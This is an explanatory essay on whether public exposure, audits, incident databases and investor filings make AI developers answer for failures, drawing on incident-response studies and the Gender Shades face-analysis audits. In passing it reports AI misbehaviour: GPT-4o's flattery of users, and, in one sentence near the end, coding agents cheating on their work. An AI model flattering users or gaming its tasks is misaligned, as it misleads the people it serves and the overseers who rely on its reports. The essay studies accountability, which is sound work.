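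An auditor with access to a company's records could find out how many reports outsiders had sent, how long staff took to answer them, and whether the company had failed to disclose any incidents. The public would benefit only if the auditors also published what they found. Illinois will require redacted audit reports from 2028, but a company that hires an auditor under a voluntary commitment could still keep the results private.

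## Does public exposure hold developers to account?

If an auditor reports only to the company that hired it, the public has to learn about faults in other ways. Developers respond to public complaints in widely different ways. OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery at length, whereas xAI answered press enquiries about Grok's sexualised images with an automated insult. Researchers have studied how often companies respond to public failures, what they tell investors, and whether the systems improve.

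### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about government in the European Union, but the definition works for companies too.

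Bad publicity can count as a consequence. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose career fell apart amid publicity about alleged nepotism and corruption. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, a researcher with no power over a developer may publish a finding that leads a regulator to act.

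However, making information public is not enough for accountability, because there may be no particular body that examines it, and the actor may be free to give any account it likes. Bovens was unsure whether interest groups and citizens' panels qualified as full forums, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions. The table applies the definition to the people and bodies that ask AI developers for answers.

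| Who asks | Must the developer answer? | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Users on social media | No | Bad publicity, cancelled subscriptions |
| Journalists and independent researchers | No | Bad publicity, attention from officials |
| A regulator such as Ofcom | Yes, within the regulator's legal powers | Fines |
| A court | Yes, once somebody has brought a case | Damages, orders to stop |

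Users who complained about GPT-4o got an explanation and a rollback, but they could not make OpenAI answer further questions, such as why its account of the hands-on testing differed from what employees told the New York Times.

### How often companies respond

The editors of the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on news articles, have tagged responses from the organisations involved since the start of 2023. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports. Of these incidents, 48 (5.0%) had at least one tagged response. The share was 5.8% among incidents added since the tagging began.

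These figures make companies look more responsive than they were. The database defines a response as an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. When the researchers read the 163 tagged reports, only five met this definition. Others described what victims, parents or lawmakers had done, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist. Even if each of the five concerned a different incident, only 0.5% of all incidents received an official response.

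Spokespeople often blamed somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented authors, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The maker of a sepsis-prediction program that made significantly more errors in a hospital than advertised pointed out that its customers could adjust it.

The official statements were not much more informative. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay and Google's admission that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies promised to learn and improve but did not say what they had learned or would do differently. OpenAI's second account of GPT-4o and Anthropic's accounts of Claude's quality problems were much more detailed, but they appeared after March 2025, too late for the study to include. The study may therefore understate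 how well the leading developers now explain their most prominent failures.

#### Who gets an answer

Incidents with an obvious company to blame were no more likely to get a response. Those in which one organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response. That is about 16 incidents, when 22 would be expected if they got responses at the same rate as the others, and with so few cases the shortfall could be due to chance.

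The pattern reversed when both the developer and the deployer were unknown. These incidents made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response, a difference too large to be due to chance. About 80% of them involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, video or audio of people. The responses came from the rest of society, since nobody knew which company to ask.

In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of female students were circulating there. Parents organised meetings and demanded a stronger response, and the police investigated. The state committed to drafting a law against making and sharing such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. Public exposure led officials to act, but the maker of the software used to create the images never had to explain itself.

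Richards and colleagues also found signs that the law made a difference. Seven of the incidents that drew a response involved harm to users of a system developed and deployed by the same organisation. In three of these, authorities held the organisation to account, for instance under existing trade or data protection law. In the other four, the response was mostly slight, such as a brief acknowledgement or the temporary removal of a feature.

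Who is harmed may also affect how a developer responds. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay insulted the public, but when one of its systems harmed another organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. The researchers suggest that organisations have more power than individual users to obtain a serious answer. This is plausible, but two cases are weak evidence. The researchers also found no response from a large technology company when something went wrong with another business's deployment of the company's language model. Users in such cases may not know whose model they are talking to.

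#### What a database built from news can show

Journalists prefer surprising and controversial stories, nearly all the articles in the database are in English, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. The researchers therefore do not claim that their figures represent AI failures in general.

The 5.8% response rate is an unreliable guide to whether a user who reports a fault will get an answer. The rate for all faults may be lower, because a company is probably more likely to answer a failure that has made the news than an unpublished complaint. But the database may also lack some company statements because nobody submitted or tagged them, which would make companies look less responsive than they are. Comparisons between types of incident are more useful than the overall rate, but small numbers limit them too.

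### What companies tell investors

Companies can ignore journalists, but US securities law requires listed companies to publish filings that describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether harm from AI systems appears in these filings.

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had developed or deployed the systems involved. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to sort the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, it agreed very closely with a human coder (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92). For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had mentioned that type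 of risk.

| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The test is lenient because a general warning counts as disclosure. In November 2024 Google's Gemini told a student to die, and the incident counts as disclosed because filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, already covered that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not cover that type of risk before or afterwards.

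Companies seldom wrote about specific incidents. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (about 1%) led to a revision that mentioned the particular product, technology or harm, and companies themselves reported just 33 (1.7%). If a filing already covered the type of risk, the company usually left the passage unchanged after the incident or revised it without adding anything about that risk. An earlier study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found disclosures about the specific incident in only 1.3% of the cases it traced.

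The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies began to disclose many types of AI risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests that they were reacting to the general rise of AI rather than to the exposure of particular failures.

The type of harm made an even larger difference. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The researchers think companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company has violated can complain or claim compensation, but disinformation harms the public, and few individuals could bring a claim. The study measured disclosures, not costs, so it cannot confirm this explanation. The explanation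 is consistent with SpaceX's listing documents, which put a figure on the legal risks connected with Grok after victims and governments had taken action.

A missing disclosure does not show that a company broke the law, because one bad answer from a chatbot may be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors. The study also excludes companies that do not file with the US regulator, including Anthropic, X and OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The rates therefore leave out companies that have faced some of the most public disputes over their models. The share of incidents that companies never disclosed also falls when the categories are broader, to 42% with seven types of risk instead of 24, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

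### Whether the systems improve

A company can fix a fault without explaining it, so counts of statements and filings miss part of the effect of exposure. The classic test of that effect concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades*, an audit published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, compared services from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. Earlier test sets consisted mostly of men with lighter skin. The auditors built a more balanced set, in which about 45% of the faces were women's and 46% had darker skin, and found large differences in accuracy between groups.

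On 19 December 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sent "Gender Shades", their audit of commercial gender classification systems, to the three companies whose products they had tested. They removed the companies' names from this copy and told each company that publication would follow. The New York Times covered the results on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three companies.

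*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. By then all three of the original companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. In the table, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, in percentage points.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
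|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |

The error rate fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies, but was still 22.5% for them at Kairos and 31.4% at Amazon.

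#### Did the audit cause the change?

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the researchers could not calculate how much those companies had improved since then. This weakness is limited, because the two companies would have needed very large gaps in 2017 to improve as much as the named companies, whose gaps shrank by about 22 points on average. Amazon would have needed a gap of about 54 points, which means that it would have misjudged the gender of one group more than half the time, worse than chance. Kairos would have needed a gap of about 45 points, well above any that the first audit found.

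IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is more direct evidence that the audit influenced them. But the comparison group had only two companies, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because it sold to the police and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit. Buolamwini also had a personal interest in the result because she co-wrote both studies.

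Companies' public statements were a poor guide to whether they fixed the problem. Kairos responded seriously to the first audit, which had not targeted it, but still had a large gap. Face++ appeared to be the least responsive company, at least in English-language sources, but reduced its gap the most. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only answers in which its system was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

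Naming several competitors at once may have helped, because each company could expect customers to compare it with the others. Amazon's later results support this idea. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 with photographs of 80 celebrities. By then an audit had named Amazon too, and Amazon's gap on gender was 0.5 points, compared with 19.1 for Clarifai, which no public audit had covered. The photographs differed from those in the earlier test, so Amazon's results are not an exact before-and-after comparison, but Clarifai's large gap shows that the new photographs were not simply too easy.

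#### What this can show about today's models

The face-analysis studies are good evidence that a public comparison can lead companies to fix a measurable fault within months, but weaker evidence about how developers will respond to faults in chatbots and agents. Each photograph in the gender test had one label that the researchers counted as correct, and they could repeat the test a year later. A chatbot's flattery, for example, is harder to define and may depend on a long conversation.

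The commercial incentives also differ. Reducing errors on darker-skinned women made the companies' products more accurate overall, and so easier to sell. A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users who enjoyed the flattery, as OpenAI's managers feared in October 2025. Exposure has to put more pressure on a developer if the fix costs it money.

Cheating by coding agents is a closer parallel to the face-analysis errors, because customers want agents that really finish their work. Gray Swan's tracker also names many competitors at once. A later round of its tests could compare the developers it named with those it left out, if someone had measured both groups beforehand.

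#### How unusual such results are

*Gender Shades* is famous partly because few audits have had such a clear effect. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. They looked for consequences such as product changes, recalls, new company policies and government restrictions. They found such impact "fairly uncommon", and only a subset of the audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

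The academic sample came mostly from computing conferences and left out journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where some influential audits may have appeared. An audit can also have effects that nobody traces back to it. But the review helps correct the tendency to judge audits by their best-known success.

Audits backed by legal power may hold developers to account more effectively. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) notes that the non-academic audits that Birhane and colleagues identified often led to significant sanctions and changes. Its example is the fine that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office imposed on TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. The office could demand an explanation and impose a penalty, which is much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than publishing an academic paper is.

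### Arguments for and against relying on exposure

#### Speed and permission

Public complaints can get results within days, as they did with GPT-4o, while Ofcom's investigation of Grok's images is still open. Researchers can also publish without anyone's consent. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the face-analysis services with the access any customer could get, and no company could veto their findings.

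The developer's own monitoring may explain some of this speed. OpenAI's staff were already watching how people used the new GPT-4o, so they might have noticed the flattery without the screenshots. To find the cause of a fault, rather than only show that it exists, an outsider usually needs information that the developer controls. Birhane and colleagues add that external auditors are vulnerable to retaliation from companies and to attacks on their methods. Safe harbours would reduce the risk of retaliation, and publishing the data and method would help others judge whether an attack on the work was fair.

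#### Faults that are easy to show

Faults that can be shown in a screenshot and embarrass someone, such as Grok's antisemitic posts, are more likely to be exposed than a gradual decline like Claude Code's. The public may also pay little attention to serious harm. Richards and colleagues found hardly any responses to incidents in which government systems had harmed the public, even though some had led to wrongful arrests.

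Planned testing can reveal some faults that would otherwise attract no publicity. A single misjudged photograph would have looked like an ordinary mistake, and it took a systematic comparison to show that darker-skinned women faced far higher error rates. Having an error rate for each company made the fault easy to report and hard to dismiss. But somebody has to choose which faults to test and pay for the work, and subjects that interest neither journalists nor funders may remain neglected. Developers should therefore also search the complaints they receive for faults that have not been publicised.

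#### Narrow repairs

A developer may fix only the problems that have been made public. In the 2019 celebrity test, Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on gender, which earlier audits had examined, but a gap of about 29 points on age estimation, which those audits had not covered. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks being audited. But age is harder to estimate than gender, and nobody had measured the age gap before the first audit, so the result does not prove that the companies neglected age.

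Repairs can also cause new problems. IBM tried to address its system's bias with a more diverse collection of faces, but took the pictures from Flickr without asking the people in them. A more accurate system can still do harm, since the police can use it for surveillance. Public pressure eventually went beyond accuracy. After the protests for racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police without a federal law. The protests probably mattered more than any audit, though campaigners had used the audit's findings for years.

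Even a narrow repair is worth having if it stops a common error. Testers can encourage broader repairs by varying the tasks and keeping some secret. They can also examine how a company works. Raji and colleagues cite studies of tax enforcement in Australia and Malaysia in which auditors checked companies' internal procedures as well as their financial accounts, and the companies went on to pay more of the tax they owed. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly examine how staff decide which related faults to look for after a complaint, which outsiders with only a user account cannot do.

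#### Developers that can ignore bad publicity

Bad publicity is a weak sanction against a company that doesn't mind it. X, for example, at first seemed unbothered when people complained about Grok's images. Richards and colleagues argue that some companies are powerful enough to survive a shameful incident without answering substantively. Others may answer in a way that serves their own plans. In its post about Tay, Microsoft presented testing the chatbot on a massive group of Twitter users as the logical next step. Richards and colleagues thought the public had good reason to question that choice.

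A developer that cares a lot about its reputation may try to look accountable without being so. *Can AI be Accountable?* cites a warning from Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to create this false impression. A company could publicise an audit of a minor feature and refuse access to a dangerous one. Readers can guard against this by checking who chose what to audit, who paid for the work, and whether the auditor could publish an unfavourable result.

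Exposure can still change how an indifferent company behaves if it reaches someone with more power, as it apparently did when regulators took up the complaints about Grok. Allmendinger and colleagues describe other changes that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues recommend that public authorities make harm to others a financial risk for the company, for instance through fines. That would give even a shameless developer a reason to respond, though the authorities would have to act much faster than they have over Grok.

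#### Lawsuits and written replies

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company repair a fault but also make it reluctant to discuss the fault. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of being sued leaves some reports unanswered. They point to SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 and backed away after a public backlash, while Anthropic opposed it from the start. This shows that developers take liability seriously, but not that liability explains why any particular report went unanswered.

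Ignoring a report is also legally risky. The finder still has a copy and perhaps an automated receipt, so a victim's lawyer could argue that the company received a warning and did nothing. For a listed company, silence can create a problem under securities law, because describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred can mislead investors. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million over how it had described the misuse of its users' data.

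Lawmakers could make it legally safer to reply to outsiders while keeping developers liable for harm. The EU's code of practice already states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a law could give developers the same assurance when they acknowledge an outsider's report. A general limit on liability would go much further and would weaken the courts, one of the few places where a developer has to answer.
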